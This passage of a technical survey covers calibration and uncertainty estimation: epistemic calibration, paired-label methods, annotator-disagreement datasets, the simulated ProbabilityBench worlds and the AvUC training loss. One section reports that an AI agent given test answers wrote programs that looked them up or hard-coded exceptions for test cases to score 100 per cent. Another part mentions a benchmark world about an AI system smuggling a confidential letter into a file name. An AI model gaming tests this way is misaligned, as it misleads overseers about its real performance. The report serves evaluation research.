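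Epistemic calibration is stricter than ordinary calibration. Suppose a model gives each of 300 patients a mean risk of 0.3, with a wide spread for 100 of them and a narrow spread for the other 200. If 40 of the first group and 50 of the second fall ill, the overall rate is 0.3, so the means are calibrated. But the rates in the two groups are 0.4 and 0.25, so the model is not epistemically calibrated.

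Hoarau proves that the spread of an epistemically calibrated model gives no information about the outcome beyond what the mean gives. If the outcome occurs at a rate of 0.3 in every group with a mean of 0.3, then knowing the spread as well as the mean doesn't help predict the outcome.

Hoarau defines the expected epistemic calibration error to measure departures from this condition. The method treats the second-order distribution as a collection of individual models, such as the members of an ensemble, and sorts inputs into bins where each member's predictions are similar. In each bin, it compares the members' average squared distance from the observed frequency with the variance of their predictions. The error is the average absolute difference between the two, weighted by bin size.

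An equation in Hoarau's own proof shows the limits of this measure. If r is the frequency of positive outcomes in a group, then

E[(r − θ)²] = (r − m)² + v.

Subtracting the variance v leaves (r − m)², the squared gap between the frequency and the mean. So with fine enough bins, the measure doesn't test whether the spread is the right size. For a large collection of trick coins, a model that puts all its weight on 0.5 and a model that puts half on 0 and half on 1 both have zero error.

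Hoarau's main experiment split CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, into ten yes-or-no tasks. Methods with similar accuracy differed substantially in epistemic calibration. DropConnect and MC-Dropout, which get many predictions from one network by randomly disabling parts of it, did comparatively well. Among the methods the measure was designed for, random forests did worst. Bayesian logistic regression did second worst, although it had been almost perfectly calibrated on artificial data that suited its assumptions. Given the equation, these differences mainly reflect how well the mean predictions match frequencies within small groups.

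### What a second label adds

The spread becomes testable when each input has two independent labels. Consider a group of inputs that a model can't tell apart, and let q be the true probability of a positive label, which may vary within the group. For one input, both labels are positive with probability q². Averaged over the group,

P(both positive) = E[q²] = m² + Var(q),

where m is now the average of q. So subtracting m² from the share of double positives gives the variance of the true probabilities. For trick coins this is 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25, and for fair coins it is 0.25 − 0.25 = 0.

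Johnson and colleagues therefore train a model to predict pairs of labels. They prove that a model is calibrated on pairs exactly when it reports the correct mean and variance of the true probabilities in each group (and the covariances, if there are more than two classes). Ordinary log loss on the pairs rewards the model for predicting them correctly.

This doesn't contradict Bengs and colleagues, because epistemic uncertainty here means the variation among inputs that the model treats as the same. A single coin has only one probability of heads, but the coins in a bag can have different probabilities, and the spread of those probabilities has a correct value.

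The "cheating" in the paper's title refers to giving the model the first label before it predicts the second. If the model's probability is already correct, the first label doesn't improve its prediction, but with a trick coin the first label determines the second.

The variance also limits how far the true probabilities can be from the model's report. If the variance is v, at most a share β of the inputs in the group can have a true probability more than √(v/β) away from the mean. For example, with v = 0.0005 and β = 0.05, at least 95 per cent of the inputs have a true probability within 0.1 of the mean.

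Pairs can even measure the error of a model that isn't calibrated. If a model reports p for an input and the two labels are y₁ and y₂, then

E[(y₁ − p)(y₂ − p)] = (q − p)².

Averaging this product over many inputs estimates the mean squared distance between the model's probabilities and the true ones, which nobody has seen. In the earlier example, a model that reports 0.3 for everyone would average 0 in world A and 0.21 in world B, the avoidable parts of its Brier score. Johnson and colleagues use such products to build confidence intervals for yes-or-no outcomes without assuming anything about how risk varies with the input. Barber's theorem doesn't rule this out, because it applies to data with one outcome per input.

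The method can also flag invented answers. It divides the probability a model gives an answer by the probability it gives the same answer after seeing that answer once. For heads on a trick coin, this ratio is 0.5/1 = 0.5. If the model is calibrated on pairs, one minus the average ratio is an upper limit on the share of its answers that the true source would never give. When Johnson and colleagues trained a small language model to describe digits of π, the rate of false answers was generally slightly below this limit. But calibration over pairs of whole sentences is hard to achieve, and some of the model's ratios were above 1, which can't happen with a calibrated model. A few exceeded 10,000, mostly for garbled answers.

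### What k labels identify

*Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* (Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues, 2024) extends this from two labels to any number k. A model is higher-order calibrated if, across all inputs to which it assigns the same second-order distribution, the true probabilities follow that distribution. The aleatoric part of the model's entropy then equals the average true entropy across those inputs.

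For a yes-or-no outcome, k independent labels per input identify the first k moments of the true probabilities in a group. These are the averages of q, q², and so on up to qᵏ, where q is an input's true probability of "yes". One label per input gives the mean, and two give the mean and variance. For each of four bags of coins, the table gives the probability that a randomly drawn coin lands heads on every toss, followed by the average entropy of a coin in nats.

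| Coins in the bag | 1 toss | 2 tosses | 3 tosses | 4 tosses | Average entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All fair | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.063 | 0.69 |
| Half two-headed, half two-tailed | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Half land heads 20% of the time, half 80% | 0.5 | 0.34 | 0.26 | 0.206 | 0.50 |
| 64% fair, 18% two-headed, 18% two-tailed | 0.5 | 0.34 | 0.26 | 0.220 | 0.44 |

With one toss per coin, all four bags look the same. Two tosses per coin distinguish the first two bags from each other and from the rest, but it takes four to distinguish the third from the fourth. The third and fourth bags have different average entropies, so two or three labels per input don't always determine the aleatoric part of the entropy. Two labels are enough if we measure uncertainty by q(1 − q), as the Brier score does, because the average of q(1 − q) depends only on the first two moments of q. That average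 is 0.16 in both the third and fourth bags.

Ahdritz and colleagues also show how quickly estimates of the full distribution improve as each input gets more labels. For yes-or-no outcomes, the share of positives among an input's k labels differs from its true probability by at most 1/(2√k) on average, which is 0.1 with 25 labels and 0.05 with 100. With more classes, the number of inputs their method needs can grow as fast as the number of classes raised to the power k.

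The labels must also be independent draws from the distribution of interest. Ahdritz and colleagues suggest collecting them from several experts, but note that a health outcome happens only once per patient. If 25 radiologists read the same mammogram, their answers show how much radiologists disagree, but the patient has only one diagnosis.

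## Where is the true uncertainty known, and what do those cases show?

Researchers have two ways to get closer to the true probability than one label per input allows. They can ask many people to label the same item, or they can invent a world and set its probabilities themselves. Multiple labels show how much people disagree about an item, which isn't always how uncertain a model should be. The probabilities in an invented world are known exactly, but they hold only in that world.

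### Many labels for one item

CIFAR-10 is a set of small photographs in ten classes, with one recorded class per image. In *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust*, Peterson, Battleday and colleagues (2019) created CIFAR-10H by collecting 511,400 further judgements of the 10,000 test images, about 51 for each. They propose the share of people who chose each class as a better estimate of the true probabilities than a single label.

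Nie, Zhou and Bansal (2020), in *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions*, built a similar dataset for text, ChaosNLI, with 100 labels for each of 4,645 items. For most items, annotators read a context and decided whether a statement about it was definitely correct, definitely incorrect or neither. One context describes a person gliding at sunrise with a huge parachute, and the statement is that the person is falling to safety. Fifty annotators chose "definitely correct" and fifty chose "neither".

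Even 100 labels leave some doubt about the shares, and five can be badly misleading. Of the five original annotators of another item, three thought that a woman wearing headphones on a bench was definitely listening to music, but 93 of the 100 new ones chose "neither". (Nie and colleagues picked most of their items because the first five annotators had split three to two, so such reversals are rarer in ordinary data.)

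Disagreement can also come from carelessness, so Nie and colleagues mixed in items on which more than 95 per cent of people had agreed, and blocked anyone who got fewer than 75 per cent of these right. They treat the remaining disagreement as a property of the population. *Decoupling the Effect of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) uses the 100 labels to estimate a "true label distribution" that models should match.

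### Why disagreement can differ from uncertainty

The instructions for ChaosNLI told uncertain annotators to pick the best category anyway. Suppose 100 people each think that "neither" is 60 per cent likely. All of them will choose it, and the labels will show no uncertainty. If instead 60 are sure of one answer and 40 are sure of another, the labels will show a lot of uncertainty although nobody is in doubt. *Subjective Logic Encodings* (2025) therefore separates disagreement between annotators from each annotator's confidence and reliability.

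Label shares also depend on what the annotators could see. This became clear when researchers used CIFAR-10H to estimate the Bayes error, the lowest error rate any classifier could achieve with the given inputs. If a yes-or-no outcome has true probability q, the best possible answer is wrong with probability q or 1 − q, whichever is smaller. The Bayes error is the average of that smaller probability over all inputs.

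In *Is the Performance of My Deep Network Too Good to Be True?*, Ishida, Yamane and colleagues (2022) merged the ten classes into two and put the label shares into this formula. The Vision Transformer, an image classifier, made fewer errors than the estimated minimum, which would be impossible if the shares were the true probabilities. It did so again on a new set of test images, so overfitting wasn't the whole explanation.

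Ishida and colleagues blame a difference in labelling. CIFAR-10's creators found pictures by searching for a class name, shrank them to 32 by 32 pixels and then had people remove the mislabelled ones. The CIFAR-10H annotators named the class from the shrunken picture alone, which is harder. When Ishida and colleagues scored the classifier against labels drawn from CIFAR-10H instead, its error was about equal to the estimated minimum or slightly above it. The shares of annotators who chose each class are a reasonable guide to what a person will call the small picture, but exaggerate the uncertainty about its recorded class.

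*Practical estimation of the optimal classification error with soft labels and calibration* (Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) suggests using the recorded classes to recalibrate the shares. It proves that one such method recovers the Bayes error as data accumulate, provided the shares rank the images correctly. Calibration alone isn't enough, because in world B a report of 0.3 for every patient is calibrated but implies a Bayes error of 30 per cent when the true error is zero.

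*Does Model Uncertainty Track Human Ambiguity?* (Singh and Pakrashi, 2026) reports that eight image classifiers all gave the same answer on 5,044 CIFAR-10H images on which the annotators didn't all agree. The paper calls such images a critical failure case. But most of the classifiers were wrong on only 8 of the 5,044, and an image counted as disputed if even one of about 50 annotators disagreed. If the aim is to predict the recorded class, the models' lack of uncertainty was justified.

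Their second dataset, photographs of faces labelled with emotions, gives more cause for concern. The classifiers were unanimous on 1,195 images that divided the annotators, and most of the classifiers were wrong on 103 of these (9 per cent). Singh and Pakrashi also point out that in real use nobody has a recorded answer to check a model's confidence against. That is a good reason to treat disagreement among annotators as a warning, but it doesn't make their vote the correct probability.

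Some tasks have expert opinions but only one outcome per case. Ishida and colleagues used reviewers' scores to estimate the Bayes error of predicting which papers ICLR, a machine learning conference, would accept. Their estimates for 2017 to 2023 range from 6.8 to 9.6 per cent. They had to assume that each decision is a random draw with a probability set by the scores. In a simulation, the designer can make such an assumption true.

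### Worlds with known probabilities

The simplest approach is to put the probabilities in the question. For *Jev thinks "I don't know", but doesn't say it*, Porcedda (2026) wrote 365 items whose exact probability is stated in the text or can be worked out from it. He tested Jev, a TypeSafe AI model that returns probabilities instead of text. Its yes-or-no probabilities were off by 0.08 on average. When it had to choose between "True" and "False" for the same propositions, its probabilities were off by 0.24.

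*Intern-Decision* (2026) includes a similar test with 24 kinds of random experiment, such as rolling dice, and *UnpredictaBench* (2026) tests whether models can generate samples from 40 known distributions. These benchmarks measure whether a model can calculate or reproduce a probability that the text determines. A doctor or a lender, however, has to learn the probabilities from past cases. *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) comes closer to this, with synthetic problems in which a model is given labelled cases and has to answer a question about a new one.

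ProbabilityBench, by Dai and colleagues, also uses labelled cases, written up as short memos about papers, companies and AI systems. Each of its worlds works in the same way:

1. The designers list the facts that can vary and give every combination of facts, called a state, a probability.
2. A fixed rule determines the outcome from the state, so anyone who knew the whole state could predict the outcome with certainty.
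3. The memo reveals only some of the facts.
4. Different states can therefore produce the same memo but different outcomes.

The true probability of a positive outcome, given a memo, is then

P(positive | memo) = (total probability of the states that produce the memo and have a positive outcome) / (total probability of all states that produce the memo).

Here is a made-up world small enough to work out by hand. A paper is sound with probability 0.5, novel with probability 0.4 and lucky with probability 0.2, all independently. A conference accepts papers that have at least two of these three qualities. The memo reveals only whether the paper is sound. Four states produce the memo "sound":

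| Novel | Lucky | Probability of the state | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.24 | Reject |
| No | Yes | 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.06 | Accept |
| Yes | No | 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.16 | Accept |
| Yes | Yes | 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.04 | Accept |

The four states have a total probability of 0.5, and the three that lead to acceptance have a total of 0.26. A sound paper's true probability of acceptance is therefore 0.26 / 0.5 = 0.52. An unsound paper has to be both novel and lucky to be accepted, so its probability is 0.04 / 0.5 = 0.08.

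The best strategy is to predict that the conference will accept every sound paper and reject the rest. This strategy is wrong for 48 per cent of sound papers and 8 per cent of unsound ones, so the Bayes error is 0.28. If the memo also revealed novelty, the Bayes error would fall to 0.10, and all the remaining error would come from luck.

ProbabilityBench's peer-review world has eight quality factors, such as novelty and technical validity. Each factor has three levels and a weight that depends on whether the paper is theoretical, empirical or applied. The conference accepts a paper if its score plus a hidden random adjustment reaches 11.5, unless the paper has a serious validity flaw. In the credit world, a company defaults if its resources, after a similar adjustment, fall short of its obligations. One memo describes a healthcare company with strong cash flow but limited access to refinancing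 during a recession. The company's exact probability of default is 0.123.

Hiding more factors raises the Bayes error:

| World | All eight factors visible | One hidden | Two hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peer review | 3.4% | 9.1% | 10.9% |
| Credit | 2.6% | 10.8% | 16.7% |

Memos also include irrelevant details, such as the number of figures in a paper. A template expresses each visible fact in its own fixed phrase, so the text conveys every visible fact and reveals no hidden ones. The probability calculated from the facts therefore also holds for the text. In a third world, the model has to judge whether an AI system has smuggled a confidential letter into a file name.

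### How close models come to the exact probabilities

Dai and colleagues gave 16 models 25 memos with their outcomes and asked for the probability of a positive outcome in new cases with one factor hidden. In the third world, the memo gave a range of letters instead of the exact one. They used 900 cases per world and measured the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the exact probabilities, which is the log loss a model could still avoid. They first moved all reports into the range from 0.001 to 0.999, because a report of zero for a possible outcome would make the divergence infinite.

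Of the 16 models, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra came closest to the true uncertainty in peer review, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 came closest in the other two worlds. Half of the models were decision models, which, like Jev, return probabilities directly. These often gave the best results for their price.

In a second experiment, Dai and colleagues varied the number of examples for Jev and for GPT-5.6 Luna, a smaller OpenAI language model. In peer review, going from no examples to 50 lowered Jev's divergence from 0.248 to 0.203 nats but raised Luna's from 0.199 to 0.411. With 50 examples, Luna did worse than a constant forecast of the conference's 24.1 per cent acceptance rate, which would have a divergence of about 0.36. But both models improved with more examples in the credit world, and Luna's results varied a lot between samples, so this doesn't show that examples generally make language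 models worse at estimating probabilities.

Some divergence from the exact probability is unavoidable, even for a model that makes the best possible use of its examples. The exact probability is what someone who knew the world's rules would report, and 25 or 50 examples can't reveal all the rules.

Other tests remove the information needed to choose between two answers. In *TypedBench*, Sharma, Duncan and colleagues (2026) had models assign priorities to customer support tickets, then deleted a line from the tickets so that two priority levels fitted equally well. One model, Jev, still gave one level an average probability of 0.89, although it had been underconfident on the ordinary questions.

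### Testing the measurements themselves

Known probabilities also let researchers check their methods for evaluating models. Dai and colleagues started with multicalibration, which requires a model to be calibrated within many overlapping groups as well as overall. For the peer review case, they used 53 groups plus the whole population, split each into ten bins by predicted probability, and took the largest weighted calibration gap as the error estimate. When they scored the true probabilities this way, the estimate was above zero at every sample size they tried, although the real error is zero.

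The cause is chance, because outcomes in a group rarely match their probabilities exactly, and the largest of up to 540 gaps will usually be one that chance has widened. The estimates do shrink as the sample grows.

Ordinary calibration error has the same problem. The earlier example of 20 predictions had an ECE of 0.10, but a perfectly calibrated model with the same confidences would average an ECE of 0.097 on samples of that size. Those 20 predictions are therefore no evidence of miscalibration. To account for this, Sharma and colleagues divide each model's ECE by the value a perfectly calibrated model would get by chance.

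Estimates of the Bayes error can be wrong too. One classic method predicts each case by copying the outcome of the most similar past case. With unlimited data, this method makes at most twice as many errors as the best classifier, so half its error rate is a lower limit for the Bayes error. With limited data, the most similar case may not be very similar, so the method makes more errors and the estimated lower limit rises. In ProbabilityBench, the estimated ranges often lay entirely above the true Bayes error even with 4,000 cases, especially when all eight factors were visible. Someone relying on these ranges could wrongly conclude that a model had no room to improve.

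Repeated labels bring a further difficulty. Suppose someone collects two labels for each company and treats the share of positive labels as its probability of default. In the credit world with two factors hidden, the resulting distribution was only 0.017 away from the correct distribution of shares, but 0.144 away from the distribution of true probabilities. (The distance is the average amount by which probabilities would have to move to turn one distribution into the other.)

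The difference comes from sampling noise. In two tosses of a fair coin, the share of heads is 0 or 1 half the time, even though the probability of heads is 0.5. The earlier method of finding the variance from pairs of labels avoids this problem because it doesn't treat the shares as probabilities.

### Perfect accuracy from looked-up answers

Dai and colleagues also asked an AI agent to write programs that predict outcomes from memos. In one condition the agent had only 50 training examples. In another it also had the test answers and was told to maximise accuracy on that test. Many of the programs in the second condition looked up the answers and scored 100 per cent.

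To evaluate such scores, Dai and colleagues calculated each program's expected accuracy, the average probability that its answers are correct given only the memos. In the hand-worked world, the best answer for a sound paper is always "accept", which is right 52 per cent of the time. A program with the answers would say "reject" for the sound papers that happened to be rejected. This matches the record, but "reject" would be right only 48 per cent of the time for other papers with the same memo. Over all papers, the program's observed accuracy would be 100 per cent, but its expected accuracy would be about 68 per cent, compared with 72 per cent for the best honest strategy.

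One program in the credit world had an observed accuracy of 100 per cent and an expected accuracy of 96.1 per cent, when 97.5 per cent was possible. Without the answer file, its observed accuracy fell to 83.8 per cent.

Taking away the answer file doesn't always expose cheating. In the file-name world, another program used the correct rule, checking whether the confidential letter appears at a certain position. But the agent also added 11 exceptions for test cases where the letter was there by chance, and the program scored 100 per cent with or without the answer file. When the letter matches, the true probability of smuggling is 26/27, so each exception replaced an answer that was 96 per cent likely to be right with one that was 4 per cent likely to be right. Across 500 cases, the 11 exceptions lowered the program's expected accuracy from 98.2 per cent, the best possible, to 96.2 per cent.

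### What carries over to natural data

The effects of chance carry over to real data because they depend on the number of cases, not their subject. A hospital that checks a perfect model on a few hundred patients will also measure some calibration error. The Bayes-error results are harder to apply to real data. Most factors in the simulated worlds are independent of each other, which makes close matches rare. The same methods might do better on real data whose features are strongly related.

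The probabilities themselves don't carry over to real cases, because they depend on the designers' choices. In the peer-review world, the hidden adjustment affects the scores of 28 per cent of papers. If the designers had doubled that to 56 per cent, the Bayes error with all factors visible would have risen from 3.4 to 6.7 per cent, but the memos would have been the same. A reader therefore can't tell from the memos which setting is right, and for a real conference nobody can look the setting up.

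Model rankings may not carry over either, since they already differ between the three worlds. Real reviews and company reports contain far more varied language than fixed templates. Knowing how real conferences work may also make a model do worse in an invented one.

*V-ECE* (2026) describes a compromise between simulated and natural data. The method starts with a real classifier's predictions, uses a second model to estimate how often each kind of prediction comes true, and draws new labels from those estimates. The classifier's calibration error on the new labels is then known exactly, and its pattern of overconfidence resembles the real one. But the method sets only the average outcome among inputs with the same prediction, so the true probability for a single input remains unknown.

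*Epidemiology of Large Language Models* (2025) compares models' probabilities with frequencies in real populations instead of using invented outcomes. Many of the datasets cover only a sample of the population, so the paper resamples them to estimate how uncertain those frequencies are. The frequencies still describe groups, so the reference class problem remains.

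## How can agreement between accuracy and uncertainty stand in for the missing truth?

Even without the true probabilities, anyone with labels can check whether each answer was right and how uncertain the model was about it. If a model is mostly uncertain when it is wrong and mostly certain when it is right, its uncertainty seems to give some indication of its reliability. Researchers first developed a measure of this pattern for street scenes, and Krishnan and Tickoo later made it part of training.

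### Measures for image segmentation

Semantic segmentation assigns every pixel of an image to a class, such as road, car or pedestrian. *Evaluating Bayesian Deep Learning Methods for Semantic Segmentation* (Mukhoti and Gal, 2018) compares Bayesian neural networks on this task. These networks have a probability distribution over their weights, the numbers that training adjusts, so running one several times on the same image gives slightly different predictions. The average of these predictions gives each pixel a class and an uncertainty score.

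Mukhoti and Gal had no correct uncertainties to compare these scores with, so they started from two requirements. A model should be accurate when it is confident, and may or may not be accurate when it isn't. The first requirement implies that an inaccurate prediction should be uncertain. But an accurate prediction can be uncertain too, because a model may be uncertain about a class that was rare in its training data and still predict it correctly.

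They divided each image into patches of 4 by 4 pixels. A patch counted as accurate if more than half its pixels had the right class, and as uncertain if its average uncertainty was above the average for a validation set. They then calculated three measures:

- accurate given certain, the share of certain patches that are accurate
- uncertain given inaccurate, the share of inaccurate patches that are uncertain
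- patch accuracy versus patch uncertainty (PAvPU), the share of all patches that are either accurate and certain or inaccurate and uncertain

PAvPU counts an accurate but uncertain patch as a failure, although the second requirement allows such patches.

The table gives some of the results on Cityscapes, a collection of city street photographs. Concrete dropout is a version of MC-Dropout that learns how often to disable parts of the network. Mutual information is the epistemic part of the entropy.

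| Network | Uncertainty score | Accurate given certain | Uncertain given inaccurate | PAvPU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Entropy | 0.953 | 0.707 | 0.656 |
| MC-Dropout | Entropy | 0.987 | 0.896 | 0.786 |
| Concrete dropout | Entropy | 0.991 | 0.914 | 0.803 |
| Concrete dropout | Mutual information | 0.967 | 0.707 | 0.853 |

With entropy as the score, both Bayesian networks beat the ordinary one on every measure. After a standard correction, the three networks had nearly the same expected calibration error (0.018, 0.016 and 0.017), which Mukhoti and Gal took as a sign that this metric misses something.

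In the last row, switching the same network from entropy to mutual information raised the share of inaccurate patches that counted as certain from 9 to 29 per cent, yet PAvPU still went up. The network's answers hadn't changed, so the gain must have come from marking fewer accurate patches as uncertain. If confident errors are the main danger, choosing between the two uncertainty scores by PAvPU alone would mean picking the wrong one.

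### Four cells and one number

Krishnan and Tickoo applied the same idea to whole predictions instead of patches. Each prediction falls into one of four cells, and accuracy-uncertainty agreement, or AvU, is the share in the two desirable ones:

AvU = (n_AC + n_IU) / (n_AC + n_AU + n_IC + n_IU)

A and I stand for accurate and inaccurate, C and U for certain and uncertain, and n for the number of predictions in a cell.

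In the earlier example of 20 two-class predictions, the model got 9 of 12 right at a confidence of 0.9 (0.33 nats) and 5 of 8 right at a confidence of 0.6 (0.67 nats). With an uncertainty threshold of 0.5 nats, the cells are:

| | Certain | Uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 9 | 5 |
| Inaccurate | 3 | 3 |

AvU is (9 + 3) / 20 = 0.6. Nine of the twelve certain predictions are accurate (0.75), and three of the six inaccurate predictions are uncertain (0.5).

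AvU depends on the threshold. At a threshold of 0.7 nats, every prediction counts as certain, and AvU equals the model's accuracy, 0.7. At 0.3 nats, every prediction counts as uncertain, and AvU equals the error rate, 0.3. So in this example, a threshold that separates the two groups gives a lower AvU than one that counts every prediction as certain.

Some agreement also arises by chance. If someone picked 8 of the 20 predictions at random and called them uncertain, the expected AvU would be 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.54, so the model's uncertainty adds only 0.06. Ma, Rai and colleagues (2024) criticize PAvPU for this in *Re-thinking Uncertainty Quantification Metrics for Semantic Segmentation* and propose a correction, the PAvPU Surplus. It subtracts the chance agreement and divides by the standard deviation of accuracy, which makes models with different error rates easier to compare. The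 surplus is 0.06 / 0.46 ≈ 0.13 for the 20 predictions and averages zero for random uncertainty.

Ma and colleagues tested eight segmentation networks on Cityscapes. They also reported results by class for two of the networks, with a separate group for patches on object edges, which contain several classes. PAvPU was higher for these mixed patches than for any single class, at about 0.85 for both networks. The Surplus for the mixed patches was slightly below zero, so uncertainty did not help identify which of them were wrong.

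Ma and colleagues also object to using one threshold for every class. Models tend to be more uncertain about rare classes such as pedestrians than about roads. A threshold that suits roads may mark most pedestrian patches as uncertain, and PAvPU then counts those patches as successes only when the model gets them wrong. They therefore recommend reporting the measure for each class separately.

### Why add anything to a proper loss?

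Log loss is strictly proper, so in theory it already rewards the right probabilities. Krishnan and Tickoo point to problems that arise in practice.

One cause of overconfidence is overfitting. A large network can memorise its training labels, and once all its training answers are right, it can keep lowering its log loss by becoming more confident. Raising its confidence in a correct answer from 0.9 to 0.99 reduces the loss from 0.11 to 0.01. That confidence is justified on the training data, where the network no longer makes mistakes, but not on new data.

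Bayesian methods should help because they average over many plausible settings of the weights, but nobody can compute the exact average for a large network. The usual approximations tend to cover only one of several good regions, which can leave the model overconfident about inputs unlike its training examples.

Distribution shift is a further problem. A model that is well calibrated on clean photographs may be badly calibrated on blurred ones, and correcting its probabilities with more clean photographs may not help. Ensembles, which average the predictions of several separately trained networks, stay better calibrated on shifted data but take more computing power and memory.

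Krishnan and Tickoo reward agreement between accuracy and uncertainty directly during training, but this doesn't remove the causes of the problem. They calculate the agreement on the same training data as the log loss, so if a network has memorised every label, it makes no errors on that data and the reward only encourages certainty. Their training images also lacked the corruptions used in the tests. Experiments are therefore needed to show whether the method helps under distribution shift.

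### Building the AvUC loss

Training adjusts a network's weights in small steps, each in the direction that lowers the loss. AvU can't guide these steps because it is a count, and a tiny change in the weights usually leaves every prediction in the same cell. The AvUC loss replaces the count with quantities that change smoothly:

1. Train the network for a few epochs, or passes through the data, with the usual loss alone.
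2. Calculate the average entropy of its accurate predictions and of its inaccurate ones, and set the threshold halfway between the two.
3. In each later batch of training examples, use this threshold to sort the predictions into the four cells.
4. Give each prediction a weight based on its confidence p and entropy u, and add up the weights in each cell to get a "soft count".
5. Put the soft counts into the AvU formula and take the negative logarithm.
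6. Multiply the result by 3 and add it to the usual loss.

In the example, the accurate predictions have an average entropy of 0.45 nats and the inaccurate ones 0.50, so the threshold is about 0.47 and the cells don't change. The weights use the hyperbolic tangent (tanh), which turns entropy into a number between 0 and 1.

| Cell | Predictions | Weight of each prediction | Value | Soft count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
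| Accurate, certain | 9 | p(1 − tanh u) | 0.617 | 5.56 |
| Accurate, uncertain | 5 | p tanh u | 0.352 | 1.76 |
| Inaccurate, certain | 3 | (1 − p)(1 − tanh u) | 0.069 | 0.21 |
| Inaccurate, uncertain | 3 | (1 − p) tanh u | 0.235 | 0.70 |

The loss is then

−ln[(n_AC + n_IU) / (n_AC + n_AU + n_IC + n_IU)]

= ln[1 + (n_AU + n_IC) / (n_AC + n_IU)]

= ln(1 + 1.97 / 6.26) ≈ 0.27.

The weights were meant to approximate the real counts. In the ideal case, an accurate prediction has a confidence near 1, an inaccurate one has a confidence near 0, and tanh u is near 0 or 1. The example is far from this ideal, and its soft counts give an agreement of 0.76 when the actual AvU is 0.6. With two classes, entropy can't exceed 0.69 nats, so tanh u can't exceed 0.6, though with ten classes tanh u can reach 0.98.

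The three confident errors contribute little to the loss. Each has a weight of 0.069, about a fifth of the weight of a correct but uncertain answer. If the model raised its confidence in these errors from 0.9 to 0.99, each weight would fall to 0.009 and the AvUC loss would drop from 0.27 to 0.25, even though the model would be worse.

Raising confidence in the three errors would increase the usual log loss, averaged over the 20 predictions, by 0.35. The AvUC term, even multiplied by 3, would fall by only 0.07. The log loss is therefore needed to offset the AvUC term's incentive to raise confidence in errors.

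Krishnan and Tickoo mainly used the loss with stochastic variational inference (SVI), a Bayesian method that gives each weight a normal distribution instead of a single value. The total loss is

expected log loss + KL(q‖prior) + β × AvUC loss,

where q is the distribution over the weights. The middle term is a Kullback–Leibler divergence that penalises moving q away from the prior, and β is the weight of 3. They present the method as a form of Bayesian decision theory, in which AvU is the utility that the model should maximise. That framework shows how to train a model for a given utility, but not whether AvU is the right one to choose.

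Krishnan and Tickoo varied β for a CIFAR-10 network and tested the results on blurred images. Accuracy hardly changed, but expected calibration error fell until β reached 3 and then rose again. The blurred images were also one of the test sets in the main experiments, so if this comparison guided the choice of 3, the main results may look slightly better than they should. Averaging over many uncertainty thresholds instead of fixing one gave similar results but took more computation.

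### Adjusting a model after training

Agreement can also guide corrections to a trained model. A classifier computes a raw score, called a logit, for each class and then converts the logits to probabilities. Temperature scaling divides all the logits by one number, T. If T is above 1, the probabilities become more even. In a two-class task, T = 2 turns a confidence of 0.9 into 0.75 and a confidence of 0.6 into 0.55. The order of the classes stays the same, so an ordinary network's answers and accuracy don't change.

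The standard method chooses the T that minimizes log loss on held-out data. Krishnan and Tickoo's variant, AvUTS, minimizes AvUC loss instead. It sets the threshold as before, using the uncorrected model's entropies on the held-out data.

The two criteria can conflict sharply. For the 20 predictions, T = 2 would lower the expected calibration error from 0.10 to 0.03 and the log loss from 0.66 to 0.61. But it would also raise every entropy above the threshold of 0.47, so all the predictions would count as uncertain. AvU would then fall from 0.6 to 0.3, and the AvUC loss would rise from 0.27 to 1.66.

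### The 2020 experiments

Krishnan and Tickoo tested their methods on two collections of photographs, ImageNet and the much smaller CIFAR-10. They trained on the original images and tested on clean and corrupted ones. They used 16 kinds of corruption, including blur, fog, frost and random noise, each at five strengths, which gave 80 corrupted versions of each test set.

The table shows results averaged over the 16 corruptions at their greatest strength. Lower is better throughout. With more than two classes, this Brier score sums the squared errors for all of them, so it can be as high as 2.

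| Method | ImageNet ECE | ImageNet log loss | ImageNet Brier | CIFAR-10 ECE | CIFAR-10 log loss | CIFAR-10 Brier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.194 | 5.23 | 0.964 | 0.315 | 2.65 | 0.785 |
| Ordinary network, temperature scaling | 0.160 | 5.09 | 0.945 | 0.199 | 1.85 | 0.697 |
| Ensemble | 0.088 | 4.60 | 0.888 | 0.161 | 1.78 | 0.639 |
| SVI | 0.119 | 4.87 | 0.922 | 0.239 | 2.02 | 0.702 |
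| SVI with AvUTS | 0.080 | 4.86 | 0.914 | 0.159 | 1.73 | 0.657 |
| SVI with AvUC loss | 0.054 | 4.71 | 0.900 | 0.137 | 1.63 | 0.646 |

Adding the AvUC loss to SVI cut the calibration error on ImageNet from 0.119 to 0.054, below the ensemble's 0.088. Log loss and Brier score also improved, though the ensemble still did better on both. These improvements matter because both scores are strictly proper and AvUC directly optimises neither. On CIFAR-10, SVI with AvUC had the best log loss and the ensemble had the best Brier score.

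The evidence for ordinary networks is weaker. On CIFAR-10, the AvUC loss reduced the calibration error of an ordinary network from 4.6 to 3.4 per cent on clean images and from 31.5 to 23.2 per cent at the strongest corruption. AvUTS did better than the AvUC loss on clean images (2.1 per cent) but worse at the strongest corruption (27.7 per cent). Standard temperature scaling beat both new methods at the strongest corruption, with an error of 19.9 per cent. On ImageNet, however, AvUTS had a lower calibration error than standard temperature scaling on heavily corrupted images.

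Krishnan and Tickoo also tested whether they could use entropy to detect images from outside the training distribution. They measured this with AUC, here the chance that a randomly chosen unfamiliar image has a higher entropy than a randomly chosen familiar one. For CIFAR-10 networks shown photographs of house numbers, the AUC was 0.994 with the AvUC loss, 0.939 for SVI without it and 0.965 for an ordinary network. For strongly blurred ImageNet pictures, it was 0.976 with the loss and 0.964 without. Ensembles were better at detecting a few kinds of corruption, including several types of noise.

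### A softer version

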